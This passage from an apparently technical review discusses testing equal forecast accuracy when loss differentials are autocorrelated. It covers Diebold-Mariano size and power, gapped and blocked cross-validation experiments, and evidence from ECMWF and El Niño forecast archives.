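If d_t is an AR(1) with coefficient ρ and shocks of standard deviation 1, the standard error of its mean in a long test period is 1/((1 − ρ)√T). With T = 100 forecasts, this is 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.0 at ρ = 0.9. An average advantage of 0.6 is therefore 3 standard errors at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.6 standard errors at ρ = 0.9.

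Coroneo and Iacone find the threshold at which the test loses its power by letting ρ move closer to one as the sample grows. If 1 − ρ shrinks in proportion to T^(−a), the standard error is proportional to T^(a − 1/2). When a is below 1/2, the standard error still shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than usual. When a is above 1/2, it grows, and the sample mean no longer converges to its expected value. One example at the threshold, a = 1/2, is ρ = 1 − 1/√T, which gives 0.86 for 50 forecasts and 0.90 for 100. Other formulas for ρ with the same a give different values, so these are not general cut-offs for real data.

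In the extreme case, a shock lasts for a fixed fraction of the test period, however long that period is. The d_t then change slowly, and may swing only once or twice in the whole test period. A variance estimate with a narrow bandwidth captures only how much d_t varies over a few steps, which is little compared with how far its average can drift from zero. The statistic therefore grows like √(T/M), where M is the bandwidth, even when the forecasts are equally accurate. If the bandwidth is a fixed fraction of T, the statistic does not grow with T, but it still exceeds the fixed-smoothing cut-offs more often than it should.

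In the last column of the table, rejections fall to 8.7% at φ = 0.85 and then rise to 64.1%. Coroneo and Iacone call the apparent power at high φ fictitious, since the test rejects about as often when the forecasts are equally accurate. At φ = 0.85 the test rejects less often when A is better than when the two are equally accurate, probably because d_t is skewed. When x happens to stay small, d_t is mostly positive and varies little, which produces false rejections in favour of B. Giving A an advantage removes some of these false rejections without adding many correct ones.

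Raising φ from 0 to 0.85 reduces power in this design in two ways. It makes x more variable, which raises the variance of d_t from 6 to about 51, and it introduces autocorrelation, which multiplies the variance of the mean by a further 3.7. Together these reduce an advantage of 1 from 4.1 standard errors to 0.7, and the higher variance of d_t accounts for more of the reduction than autocorrelation does.

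The most cautious version of the test that Coroneo and Iacone tried estimates the long-run variance from only the slowest cycle in d_t. With 100 forecasts, it rejected a true null hypothesis 9.2% of the time at φ = 0.9, but still 32.0% of the time at φ = 0.99. Its power at φ = 0 was only 58.2%.

### Naive benchmarks

In this design, B is a constant, which is a typical naive benchmark. The error of a constant forecast is the series minus that constant, so it has the same autocorrelation as the series. The one-step errors of a no-change forecast are usually less persistent. For a slow-moving series, a constant or a long-run average is therefore likely to produce more dependent differentials than a no-change forecast. Using a better competitor does not remove the dependence that comes from the benchmark.

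Coroneo and Iacone illustrate this with euro-area inflation in the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. They compared an AR(1) model, refitted on a rolling ten-year window, with a constant forecast of 2% and a ten-year rolling average. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the average squared error was 0.135 for the model, 1.418 for the constant and 0.970 for the rolling average. The model's losses had an autocorrelation of −0.09 at a lag of one quarter. But the loss differentials had autocorrelations of 0.86 against the constant and 0.85 against the rolling average, almost the same as those of the benchmarks' own losses.

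Two quarters ahead, the rolling average still had nearly three times the model's average loss (1.017 against 0.350). The Diebold-Mariano statistic was 2.84 with a bandwidth of 2 and 2.42 with a bandwidth of 3, both significant at the 5% level. With a bandwidth of 6 it was 1.92, which is not significant even at the 10% level. Coroneo and Iacone discard the results from the narrowest bandwidths because of likely size distortion, and advise caution even about a bandwidth of 6. They warn that it may be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than one nearly as good.

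They recommend testing d_t for a unit root, the case ρ = 1, before comparing forecasts. In the inflation example, the test did not reject a unit root in d_t for either benchmark at a one-quarter horizon. This is a useful warning, but unit root tests have low power in short samples. Coroneo and Iacone interpret similar results for the forecast errors as evidence of persistence, not necessarily of a unit root.

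### When long-lasting dependence lowers the size

Dependence over many lags does not always cause false rejections. Shin and Schor simulated a series with a small positive mean, a forecast A that is always zero, and a forecast B that averages the latest m values. They chose the mean so that A and B had equal expected losses, ran 5,000 repetitions of each setting, and averaged the results over m = 25, 75, 125 and 175. Since B's windows overlap, d_t is autocorrelated up to lag m − 1. The original Diebold-Mariano test ignores this autocorrelation for one-step forecasts, yet it rejected in only 4.7% of samples of 75 and 2.5% of samples of 1,000.

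The autocorrelations in this design are negative. An unusually high value today tends to favour the rolling average over zero, because the average is more often positive. But the same value then enters the average and pulls it away from the true mean, which makes later forecasts worse. For large m, the covariances give a long-run variance of about two-thirds of the variance of d_t, so the size would be about 1.6% in a very long test period.

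*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* also finds both too many and too few rejections, using 10,000 simulated samples. With moderately skewed shocks, the original Giacomini-White test rejected too often with a rolling window of three observations and too rarely with a window of 30. With more strongly skewed shocks, it rejected far too often even with 20,000 forecasts. Estimating the long-run variance reduced this over-rejection but did not eliminate it. A t-test on the means of two subsamples rejected about 6% of the time.

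The t-test on block means is less reliable in a second design by Shin and Schor, where one-step differentials have no autocorrelation. With 1,000 forecasts and five blocks, it rejected 9.6% of the time, while the original Diebold-Mariano test rejected 4.9%. Autocorrelation cannot explain the difference, and checking the differentials for it would not reveal the problem.

In short samples, even a test with the correct size can often miss a real difference in accuracy. In the first design, Shin and Schor gave B a window of 25, too short for it to match A's accuracy, and adjusted the cut-offs so that every test had the correct size. With 75 one-step forecasts, the tests detected the difference in only 9% to 13% of samples.

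### What a simulated series leaves out

An autoregressive or moving-average process for d_t usually has a constant mean, a constant variance and normal shocks. Real differentials may have none of these. In their 2024 paper on changing accuracy, Harvey and colleagues point out that if the errors average zero, the expected d_t under squared error is the difference between the two error variances. If one forecast's errors become more variable in a crisis, the mean of d_t shifts too. In their simulations, their modified test performs better than the standard one when the mean changes.

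Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, address two other omissions: estimation error in the forecasts and brief episodes of unequal accuracy. They find that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters typically beats autoregressive and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions, and is about as accurate in calmer times. A simulation in which d_t has a constant mean contains no such episodes. To detect them, their test uses the largest absolute average of d_t over short rolling windows instead of one average over the whole test period.

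Short windows also make estimation error less important when the aim is to compare the underlying models rather than their fitted versions. With 800 training observations, an error in a fitted parameter is typically proportional to 1/√800, and it affects every differential until someone refits the model. The sampling noise in an average of n differentials is proportional to 1/√n, so the ratio of estimation error to sampling noise is roughly √(n/800). This is 0.5 for a full test period of 200 and 0.16 for a window of 20. A simulation that generates d_t directly has no fitted parameters, so it omits this source of dependence.

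When extreme losses are common enough to make the variance infinite, the long-run variance does not exist, so no choice of bandwidth can estimate it. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) simulated this case using shocks with a tail index between 1 and 2, a range in which the mean still exists. With symmetric shocks, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected about as often as a test based on subsampling. With extremely skewed shocks and a tail index of 1.5 or less, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true null hypothesis far more than 5% of the time. The subsampling test's rejection rate was generally much closer to 5%, and moved closer as the sample grew.

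## Experiments comparing train-test splits with and without a gap

Some experiments compare ways of splitting a series into training and test data, unlike simulations that generate the loss differentials directly and so have no split. The researcher sets aside the last part of a series and estimates a model's error by applying each of several split designs to the earlier part. The researcher then refits the model on the whole earlier part, measures its error on the data set aside, and checks which estimate came closest. These experiments assess the accuracy of error estimates, but they do not show that a gap makes a paired test valid unless they also count false rejections.

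### Three effects of changing the split

Replacing a random split with a forward split and a gap removes look-ahead (training on data from after the test period), weakens the correlation between training and test data, and leaves the model with less training data. Because these changes happen together, a researcher cannot tell which of them changed the estimate. The table compares common designs when the researcher divides the data into ten parts and tests on one part at a time.

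| Design | Trains on later data | Test points next to training data | Share of data used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | yes | nearly all | 90% |
| Blocked cross-validation | yes | only at the edges of the block | 90% |
| Blocked, with a short gap | yes | none | slightly under 90% |
| Forward, growing training set | no | only at the start of the block | 10% to 90% |
| Forward, with one part as a gap | no | none | 10% to 80% |

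Random and blocked cross-validation use the same amount of training data, and both can train on observations later than the test points (look-ahead), so a difference between their results comes mainly from how close the training points are to the test points. Adding a short gap to the blocked design also changes little besides this closeness. Blocked and forward designs differ in both look-ahead and the amount of training data, so comparing them does not separate the two effects.

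A split can have a gap without being a forward split. The traffic-forecasting study *Data re-uploading in Quantum Machine Learning for time series* (2025) drops data on both sides of each test block but still trains on later blocks.

### When ordinary cross-validation works

Bergmeir and Benítez (*On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, 2012) compared six procedures on synthetic and real series, using four regression and machine-learning methods. They found no practical harm from the dependence that cross-validation ignores, and cross-validation gave more robust model selection than a single test on the last part of the series. They still recommended blocked cross-validation, which uses all the data and avoids most of the theoretical problem of dependence.

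*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for the exception that Hewamalage and colleagues make for autoregressive models of stationary series with uncorrelated errors. In an AR(1) with coefficient φ, estimated as φ̂ from the training rows, the error on a test row is ε_t − (φ̂ − φ)y_{t−1}, where ε_t is the new shock. The squared error is the sum of the squared shock, a squared estimation error, and the cross-product −2ε_t(φ̂ − φ)y_{t−1}. Cross-validation is too optimistic if φ̂ is partly fitted to the test row's own shock, because the cross-product is then negative on average. But φ̂ depends on the training rows through the products of their inputs and their shocks. If no shock helps to predict another, the cross-product averages roughly zero, even when a training row and a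 test row share observations.

A model that leaves autocorrelation in its errors loses this protection. For example, if the average of 100 observations is used to forecast an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.9 and variance 1, the expected squared error on data far in the future is 1.17. Leaving out one observation in the middle and predicting it from the average of the other 99 gives an expected squared error of only 0.81, because that average includes neighbours correlated with the missing value. Removing another 20 observations on each side raises the figure to 1.15, so a gap corrects nearly all of the bias here. But the gap would overstate the error for a forecaster who only needs the value one step after the training data, where the expected squared error is 0.99.

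### A direct test of a short gap

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, ran the same blocked design with and without a gap of five observations on each side of the test block. Each simulated series had 10,000 observations from an autoregression with one to five lags. Schnaubelt used the first 8,000 observations to estimate the error and the last 2,000 to check the estimate. The models were linear regression, random forests and small neural networks, and each used the latest five values as inputs. Schnaubelt repeated this 1,000 times for each type of series.

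The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the estimated error and the later error for linear regression, in percentage points of the series' variance. "Rolling origin" here means testing on all the data after each training set, and "growing window" means testing only on the next block.

| Series | Random | Blocked | Blocked with gap | Rolling origin | Growing window | Last 10% only |
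|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Mean jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients shrink by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients wander | 16.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in a cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The gap made no visible difference for any of these series, and the results with and without it were almost as close for the other two kinds of model. However, the experiment could hardly have shown a difference. Only about 1% of the 800 observations in each test block were within five steps of the training data, so even a large bias at the edges would barely have changed the average. The gap also removed only ten of 7,200 training observations, which could hardly have harmed the fit. These results support omitting a short gap when the test blocks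 are long. With blocks of 20 observations, half of the test points would be within five steps of the training data, and the gap could matter more.

Blocking made a larger difference than the gap, but only when the series was changing. If the mean jumps, later data may be at a new level. A blocked split imitates this better than a random split, whose training set contains observations from every level that occurs in the test set.

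### Drift against training data

The forward designs did better when the coefficients drifted in one direction or wandered, and worse when the series was stationary or the coefficients moved in a cycle. Schnaubelt explains this with an approximation for an AR(1) whose coefficient changes slowly. Leaving out a term for changes within the training period, the share of variance that the fitted model explains is

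R² ≈ φ_v² − (φ_v − φ_t)² − (1 − φ_t²)/n,

where φ_t is the coefficient in the middle of the training period, φ_v is the coefficient at the test point, and n is the number of training observations. The middle term is the cost of drift, which does not shrink with more data. The last term is the cost of estimating the coefficient.

With φ_t = 0.5 and φ_v = 0.45, the drift term is 0.0025 and the estimation term is 0.75/n, so the two are equal at 300 training observations. In a shorter series, a design that trains on half the data exaggerates the model's later error mainly because it estimates the coefficient poorly. In a longer series, how the design handles drift matters more. Cross-validation tests a model on data that lie between its training observations or just before them, where the coefficient is close to its training average. A forward design tests the model on data that follow the training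 observations, as in actual use.

Schnaubelt's simulations follow this pattern. When the coefficients shrank by 10% over the whole series, cross-validation was more accurate for series shorter than about 2,000 observations, and forward designs were more accurate for longer ones. At a fixed length of 10,000, all designs except a single test on the last 10% of the data performed similarly when the coefficients shrank by less than about 6%. Forward designs were the most accurate from there up to about 18%. Beyond that, the single test was the most accurate because it was nearest in time to the data that had been set aside.

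A small training set was also a greater disadvantage for the more flexible models. On the stationary series, a rolling window containing 40% of the data had a typical error of 1.9 points for linear regression but 2.6 for random forests.

### How many observations a gap removes

Removing the neighbours of test points deletes far more training data when the split creates many boundaries between training and test rows. Blocked cross-validation creates at most two boundaries per test block, while random cross-validation creates them throughout the series. "Modified" cross-validation, which McQuarrie and Tsai described in 1998, keeps the random test points and deletes every training row close to one of them. With ten random folds and five rows deleted on each side of a test point, a training row is kept only if none of its ten nearest neighbours is in the test set. This has probability 0.9¹⁰,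 or 35%, so the model loses about two-thirds of its training data.

When a model has many lags, cross-validation with randomly assigned folds loses almost all its training data if the rows near each test row are removed. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) included this design among the eleven it compared, and removed as many observations as the model had lags. Some of the series had 30 lags and 2,100 observations for estimating the error. If the rule meant 30 rows on each side of a test row, only about three of the 1,890 training rows would survive in each fold. A poor estimate from such a small training set is weak evidence about the effect of dependence. In blocked cross-validation of the same series, the same rule removes at most 60 training rows per fold, about 3%.

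Cerqueira and colleagues also tested a forward design with and without a gap of one block, which was 210 observations for a series of 3,000 values. The gap moves each test block further from its training data and also shrinks the training sets. If estimation error is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, adding the gap raises the average error over the rounds from 3.1 to 3.4 times that of the final model. Most of the shortage of training data therefore comes from the growing window, which starts with a single block.

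Results for this gap were mixed. On simulated series of 200 values from a three-lag autoregression, the forward design with the gap ranked first of the eleven. On series from a moving-average process, where the influence of a shock ends after one step, blocked cross-validation with a gap ranked first and the forward designs ranked last. Because dependence in the moving-average process is so short, the ranking there probably reflects the loss of training data more than the removal of correlation.

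### Stationary and non-stationary real series

Cerqueira and colleagues then used 62 real series, mostly half-hourly, hourly or daily, including water consumption, solar radiation and share prices. They estimated the error of a rule-based regression model from the first 70% of each series and compared the estimate with the model's error on the last 30%. Overall, the most accurate estimates came from forward designs (those that test only on data later than the training data) with either one test period or ten randomly placed ones. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error on the last 30%, while forward designs tended to overestimate it.

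A statistical test classified 31 of the 62 series as stationary. Ordinary random cross-validation had the best average rank on these, but it was among the worst on the other 31, where testing on later data did best. In the 2020 journal version of the study, which used 174 series, blocked cross-validation was instead the best design for stationary series, and random cross-validation was one of the worst. Repeated tests on later data were again best for non-stationary series. Testing on later data also ranked better without a gap block than with one.

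The earlier result for stationary series was weakly supported. If the eleven designs were equally good, chance alone could easily make the average ranks of two given designs differ by 1.6, even over 31 independent series. These series were not independent, because nine of them were share prices of aerospace companies over the same four years. A design that happened to suit one of the nine probably suited several. The larger collection deserves more weight, though average ranks do not measure how much the designs differed in accuracy.

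Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of stationary simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect. This need not contradict Schnaubelt's result, because without drift there is no reason for greater length to favour a forward design. In the 2020 version, they lengthened 90 real series step by step to 1,000 values, and the ranking again stayed much the same. Lengthening a real series also gives it more time to drift, whereas Schnaubelt added observations while holding the total drift fixed.

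### Time-ordered tweets

The contrast between random and blocked splits is clearest in a study of text classification, *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues, 2018). The study used about 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages, labelled by native speakers as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers formed 138 training sets, each followed by a test set of up to 10,000 later tweets, and used one type of classifier throughout. They measured agreement between the classifiers and the human labels by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the later tweets, alpha was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

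| Design | Median error of the estimated alpha |
|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.046 |
| Blocked cross-validation | +0.009 |
| Forward, training and test sets 9:1, 20 samples | −0.020 |
| Forward, training and test sets 9:1, 10 samples | −0.023 |
| Forward, training and test sets 2:1, 10 samples | −0.031 |

The two cross-validation designs in the table used the same proportion of training data and the same balance of labels, so the extra optimism of 0.037 comes from mixing tweets from the same days and topics between the training and test sets. Look-ahead cannot explain it, because both designs trained on later tweets. The forward designs were too pessimistic, especially with the smaller training share, which is consistent with a shortage of training data being part of the cause.

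Mozetič and colleagues did not test a gap. They accept that retweets and replies probably make the estimates too favourable, but argue that the comparison still holds because they ignored this dependence consistently. That argument is doubtful for the random design, where a retweet is often in a different fold from the original. In a blocked or forward design, this happens mainly near a boundary.

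The study's significance test is a good example of handling dependent results. The 138 training sets overlap, since each one for a language contains all the shorter ones, so the study averaged the absolute errors within each language and applied the signed-rank test to the 13 pairs of averages. Blocked cross-validation was more accurate than random cross-validation at the 1% level. The best blocked and forward designs did not differ significantly.

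### Leakage in a neural forecaster

Albelali and Ahmed tested their warning about cutting input windows before the split by comparing the resulting error with the error when they cut the windows afterwards. They trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on 1,462 daily temperatures and ran each setting ten times. In a single chronological split, the effect of cutting the windows first ranged from a 2.5% higher error to a 2.6% lower one. With ten blocked folds, cutting first lowered the error by 4% to 7% for one-step forecasts, 19% for two-step forecasts and 21% for three-step forecasts.

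Windows that straddle the boundaries probably do not explain the largest figures, and something else may have differed between the runs. At three steps with ten inputs, a window and its target span 13 days, so about 12 of the 146 rows in each fold straddle a boundary. Predicting all 12 perfectly would lower the root-mean-square error by only about 4% unless the model also changed. The training sets differed slightly, but a few extra rows among 1,300 would not normally have such a large effect. The leaky ten-fold error was also lower for two-step forecasts (1.68) than for one-step forecasts (1.86), although the longer horizon should be harder.

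The ten-fold version without straddling windows still trained on years after the test period, so it removed overlap but not look-ahead. Albelali and Ahmed recommend a buffer where folds would otherwise overlap, but they did not vary its length or check the estimates against later data. Their results suggest that a single chronological split is less sensitive to careless windowing, but do not establish how long a gap a neural forecaster needs.

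### Bias in a comparison of two forecasts

Bias in the error estimates does not harm a paired comparison if it is the same for both models, because it cancels in d_t. Schnaubelt's experiment on share prices shows how far the biases can differ. The models predicted whether each of 250 stocks from the S&P 500 would beat the day's median return. Each replication had 1,000 days of data, with the last fifth set aside.

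| Design | Logistic regression: error underestimated by | Random forest: error underestimated by | Resulting advantage to random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Blocked | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Blocked with gap | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Rolling origin | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The figures are percentage points of misclassified cases. A random split makes the random forest look 0.39 points better relative to logistic regression than it later proves to be. This bias is large because models in this field typically classify only about 54% of cases correctly. Blocking removes most of the bias, adding a gap does not reduce it further, and the forward design removes nearly all the rest. Five days is a short gap for these models, whose inputs include returns over as many as 240 days.

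With a forward split, the average d_t is therefore close to the difference a user would see later. A researcher who applied a sign test to every stock on every test day would still be treating the 250 results from each day, and results from neighbouring days, as independent.

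## Evidence from archives of weather and climate forecasts

Unlike a simulation, an archive of past forecasts contains real dependence, but nobody knows whether the forecasts are equally accurate. Weather centres, which run their systems every day for years, can solve this problem by running one system twice with a difference too small to matter scientifically. The two runs are then equally accurate by construction, so any test result that rejects equal accuracy is a false positive.

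### One forecasting system run twice

*Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) uses an archive of forecasts from three versions of the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each version produced 1,885 forecasts, one every 12 hours from January 2011 to July 2013. The control used all the usual observations. The satellite-denial version left out data from one of seven satellite instruments that measure atmospheric temperature. The noise version changed only the number of parallel computer processes. This affects the order in which the computer adds some numbers, which alters the rounding. Chaos soon turns the rounding differences into visibly different forecasts.

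The loss was the root-mean-square error in the height at which air pressure is 500 hectopascals (roughly 5.5 km up) over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. In five-day forecasts, this error reaches 65 metres in winter and can drop to 20 metres in summer, and periods of high or low error last a week or more. The control's errors had an autocorrelation of 0.76 at a lag of 12 hours and 0.6 at 24 hours. When Geer subtracted them from the errors of the satellite-denial version, the autocorrelation of the differences was only 0.15 at 12 hours, 0.07 at 24 hours and about zero beyond that.

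The forecast horizon alone would suggest much more dependence. A five-day forecast made every 12 hours has h = 10, so neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten steps, and d_t could be autocorrelated up to lag 9. Nearly all of the shared error cancelled in d_t, as Diebold and Lopez thought it might. Keeping only every tenth differential would therefore discard 90% of the data to remove very little dependence.

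Removing the instrument raised the average five-day error by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%. The standard deviation of d_t was 1.77 metres and almost as large in the noise experiment (1.62), so most of the variation came from chaos rather than the missing instrument. The effect is clear over the whole archive, with a t-statistic of 4.5. But in blocks of 60 forecasts (a month of testing), the uncorrected t-test detected it in only 5 of 31 blocks. The same test also found an apparent effect of the noise in 3 of 31.

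### False rejections by the uncorrected t-test

To measure the false rejection rate more precisely, Geer used forecasts four and ten days ahead in both hemispheres. These four sets of differentials are nearly uncorrelated with one another, so together they give 124 tests of 60 forecasts each. If the true false rejection rate were 5%, about six tests would reject the null hypothesis, and the chance of 14 or more rejections would be about 0.4%. The uncorrected t-test rejected it in 14 tests, or 11%.

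Geer's correction multiplies the standard error of the mean by an inflation factor k. In the noise experiment, the k needed was about 1.18 for blocks of 60 forecasts and 1.22 for blocks of 30, with sampling errors of 0.08 and 0.06. If k is 1.22, the usual cut-off of 1.96 is 1.61 true standard errors from zero, so the uncorrected test should reject a true null hypothesis 11% of the time, as observed. With the correction, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 6 of the 124 cases.

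Extreme values of d_t were more common than in a normal distribution, but they did not cause the false rejections. When Geer simulated independent differentials with similarly heavy tails, the t-test worked as expected. Simulated normal differentials with the measured autocorrelations reproduced the false rejections.

Geer did not apply the sign test or the signed-rank test. For Gaussian differentials with autocorrelations of 0.15 and 0.07, the formulas for dependent signs and ranks give a true size of about 8% for the sign test and 10% for the signed-rank test. Both tests would reject too often on such data, but by much less than in the AR(1) example with coefficient 0.5.

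Even a test with the correct size produces false rejections if a researcher runs it often enough. Geer counts about four independent scores per experiment, so comparing three experiments with a control takes 12 tests and carries a 46% chance of at least one false rejection.

### Why the first-order correction was too small

ECMWF already used a correction based on an AR(1) model in one of its software packages. For an autocorrelation of 0.15 at lag 1, the model implies 0.15² = 0.02 at lag 2, but the measured value was 0.07. The AR(1) formula gives k = √(1.15/0.85) = 1.16, while an AR(2) model, which uses both measured autocorrelations, gives 1.22. The AR(1) correction was adequate when forecasters scored one forecast a day, but too small when they scored two.

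The shortfall is small here, since using a k of 1.16 instead of 1.22 gives the test a size of about 6%. First-order corrections are still used. For example, *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a paper on AI weather models, calculates an effective sample size from the lag-1 autocorrelation of d_t alone. For the ECMWF differentials, this method would give an effective sample size of 74% of the number of forecasts, compared with 67% under the AR(2) model.

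Estimating k from a short test period can cause larger errors. In Geer's simulations, where the true k was 1.22, estimates from 360 forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.09, and estimates from 60 forecasts ranged from 0.65 to 1.98. Geer therefore recommends taking k from a large archive.

Even the AR(2) model failed for forecasts eight to ten days ahead, giving a k close to 1 when the noise experiment showed that about 1.2 was needed. Very small autocorrelations at many lags could explain this. For k to be 1.2, the autocorrelations need only sum to 0.22, which could mean 0.011 at each of 20 lags. Even with 1,885 forecasts, the standard error of a single autocorrelation is about 0.023, too large to detect values that small.

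Geer also calculated how much testing is necessary to detect a 0.5% change in the five-day error at different spacings.

| Time between forecasts | k | Forecasts needed | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.22 | 424 | 212 |
| 24 hours | 1.07 | 327 | 327 |
| 48 hours | 1.00 | 286 | 572 |

Spacing forecasts further apart makes each one more informative, but the test takes longer. Most of the computing at a weather centre usually goes into processing observations continuously between forecasts, so Geer advises keeping the forecasts 12 hours apart and correcting the standard error.

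### El Niño forecasts as a random walk

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and lasts for many months. DelSole and Tippett compared forecasts of a monthly index of sea surface temperature in that region from a North American collection of climate models. Each forecast was made about two and a half months ahead, and the forecast closer to the observed value counted as the better one for that month.

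DelSole and Tippett display the sign test as a random walk that starts at zero and moves up one step when A wins and down one step when B wins. If A has won K of N months, the walk is at K − (N − K) = 2K − N. If the steps are fair and independent, this position has a standard deviation of √N, so the sign test rejects at approximately the 5% level when the walk ends outside ±1.96√N. If we count B's wins as upward steps in the demand table, the walk falls to −2 and then climbs to 6, just inside the limit of 6.2.

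The slope of the walk, unlike the final count, shows when one forecast began to do better. DelSole and Tippett corrected each model for its average error in 1982–98 and began scoring with forecasts made in January 1999. Within a few years, every other model was significantly ahead of the US model CFSv2. New satellite data had entered the CFSv2 system in October 1998 and probably shifted its forecasts, so the correction was out of date from the start of the test period. In walks that begin in 1982, the slope changes around 2000.

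DelSole and Tippett suggest using the display to monitor forecasts in real time, but the limits are valid only for an end date chosen in advance. Even a fair walk eventually crosses them, so a forecaster who checks every month and stops at the first crossing will reject a true null hypothesis far more often than 5% of the time.

### Persistence or greater skill

The monthly results were not independent. DelSole and Tippett tried skipping months, using the residuals of autoregressive models, and applying Bonferroni corrections. None fully dealt with the dependence, and the conclusions varied with the method and with the models under comparison. Forecast errors were still correlated after 12 months. For comparison, an AR(1) series with a monthly coefficient of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.28 after a year. Keeping one forecast a year from 1999 to 2014 would leave only 16 forecasts, and one model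 would have to win at least 13 for the sign test to reject the null hypothesis.

DelSole and Tippett therefore applied the test to every month and redefined the null hypothesis to be that the months are independent trials and that each model has a 50% chance of winning each one. A rejection can mean that the chances are unequal, that the months are dependent, or both. They argue that a rejection is useful in any of these cases, because if A has been winning and its advantage persists, a forecaster who combines the two forecasts should give A more weight. They do not specify how much more.

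The test has the correct size for this null hypothesis, but a rejection no longer establishes that one model is better on average, because persistence alone can cause a rejection. DelSole and Tippett nevertheless use the results to rank the models by skill. They rank CCSM4 last for 1999 to 2014. For 2011 to 2014, with updated bias corrections, it was significantly better than three other models, including one from the top group. The new corrections may explain the reversal, but a ranking that depends so much on the period and the correction is weak evidence of lasting differences in skill.

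The argument about weighting is also incomplete, because the total count ignores the order of the wins. If A wins 95 months in a row and B wins the next 95, the walk returns to zero and the test does not reject, although a forecaster would have reason to favour B. If the dependence lasts only a few months, last month's winner is a better guide than the overall winner. Dufour's test on products of neighbouring values comes closer to showing whether a model that has just won is likely to win again, which is what the forecaster needs to know.

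Other methods are designed to account for the dependence. In a talk on forecasts several weeks ahead, DelSole described a permutation method intended to remain valid when forecasts are serially correlated. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), which presents an El Niño forecasting model, uses a block bootstrap that draws from 36 start years and keeps all forecasts from the same year together. The paper acknowledges that one-year blocks may not preserve all the dependence, because El Niño events and its 18-month forecasts extend across calendar years. DelSole and Tippett found correlations after 12 months, which makes this a serious concern.

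### Two forecasts of the same events

*Comparing Forecast Skill*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, deals with dependence between forecasts rather than over time. Standard tests for a difference between two correlations or two mean squared errors assume that each forecast has its own independent sample of events. DelSole (2018) explains in *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment* that two forecasts of the same events share their observations, so their skill estimates are related. A run of easy years makes both forecasts look good, and tests that ignore this relationship tend to miss real improvements.

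*Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, 2017) includes an example with two sets of summer temperature forecasts covering 17 years. One set started from the actual soil and snow conditions each year, and the other from average conditions. In western Africa the two sets had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and their correlations with the observed temperatures differed by 0.06. A test that treated the forecasts as independent gave a p-value of 0.37, while one that allowed for their correlation rejected equal skill at the 5% level. Serial correlation was negligible, so it cannot explain the difference between the tests.

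*Comparing Forecast Skill* reviews four suitable tests: the sign test, the signed-rank test, a permutation test, and the Morgan-Granger-Newbold test, which checks whether the sum of the two errors is correlated with their difference. All four allow for dependence between forecasts of the same event, but in their basic forms they assume that different events are independent.

*Distillation of CNN Ensemble Results for Enhanced Long-Term Prediction of the ENSO* (2025) compares two ways of averaging El Niño forecasts with a paired t-test, and states that comparing them over identical years addresses temporal autocorrelation. But pairing removes only the difficulty that both methods share in a given year, so the differences between their errors still need to be checked for autocorrelation.

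### Why pairing worked better in one archive

Suppose both forecasts share an error u, to which A adds its own error a and B adds b. Under squared error,

d_t = (u + a)² − (u + b)² = (a − b)(a + b + 2u).

If a and b are constant biases, d_t has exactly the same autocorrelation as u. For example, if A has a warm bias of 0.2 degrees and B has a cold bias of 0.2 degrees, then d_t = 0.8u. B has the smaller error whenever the shared error is warm, so if warm errors last for a year, B has the smaller error for that whole year.

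Suppose that a and b are fresh random draws from the same distribution at every step, independent of u. Swapping them reverses the sign of d_t and leaves its size unchanged, so the sign test and the signed-rank test are both exact, however persistent u is.

The ECMWF experiments are close to this second case. The versions share a forecasting model and nearly all their observations, so they have almost the same biases, and most of the remaining difference is chaotic. Some dependence remains, probably because each new forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere that builds on the previous short forecast. The El Niño models are closer to the first case because they have different biases and the ocean changes slowly. Their monthly forecasts look two and a half months ahead, so overlapping horizons could explain correlations over two or three months, but not over 12. Correcting the biases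 using earlier years does not solve the problem if the biases later change, as they did for CFSv2, and a longer gap before the test period would only make the corrections older.

DelSole and Tippett also compared forecasts in the El Niño archive that came from the same model and differed only in their starting conditions, and the results support this explanation. For most models, the number of wins was consistent with fair, independent trials, even though these forecasts covered the same slow-moving ocean. Most of the exceptions had a plausible cause. In CCSM3, for example, one forecast did worse than the others. For each calendar month, it started from the same atmosphere, land and ice conditions every year, which could have given it a recurring bias. This evidence is indirect, because DelSole and Tippett report that forecast errors were persistent but do not give autocorrelations for the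 loss differentials.

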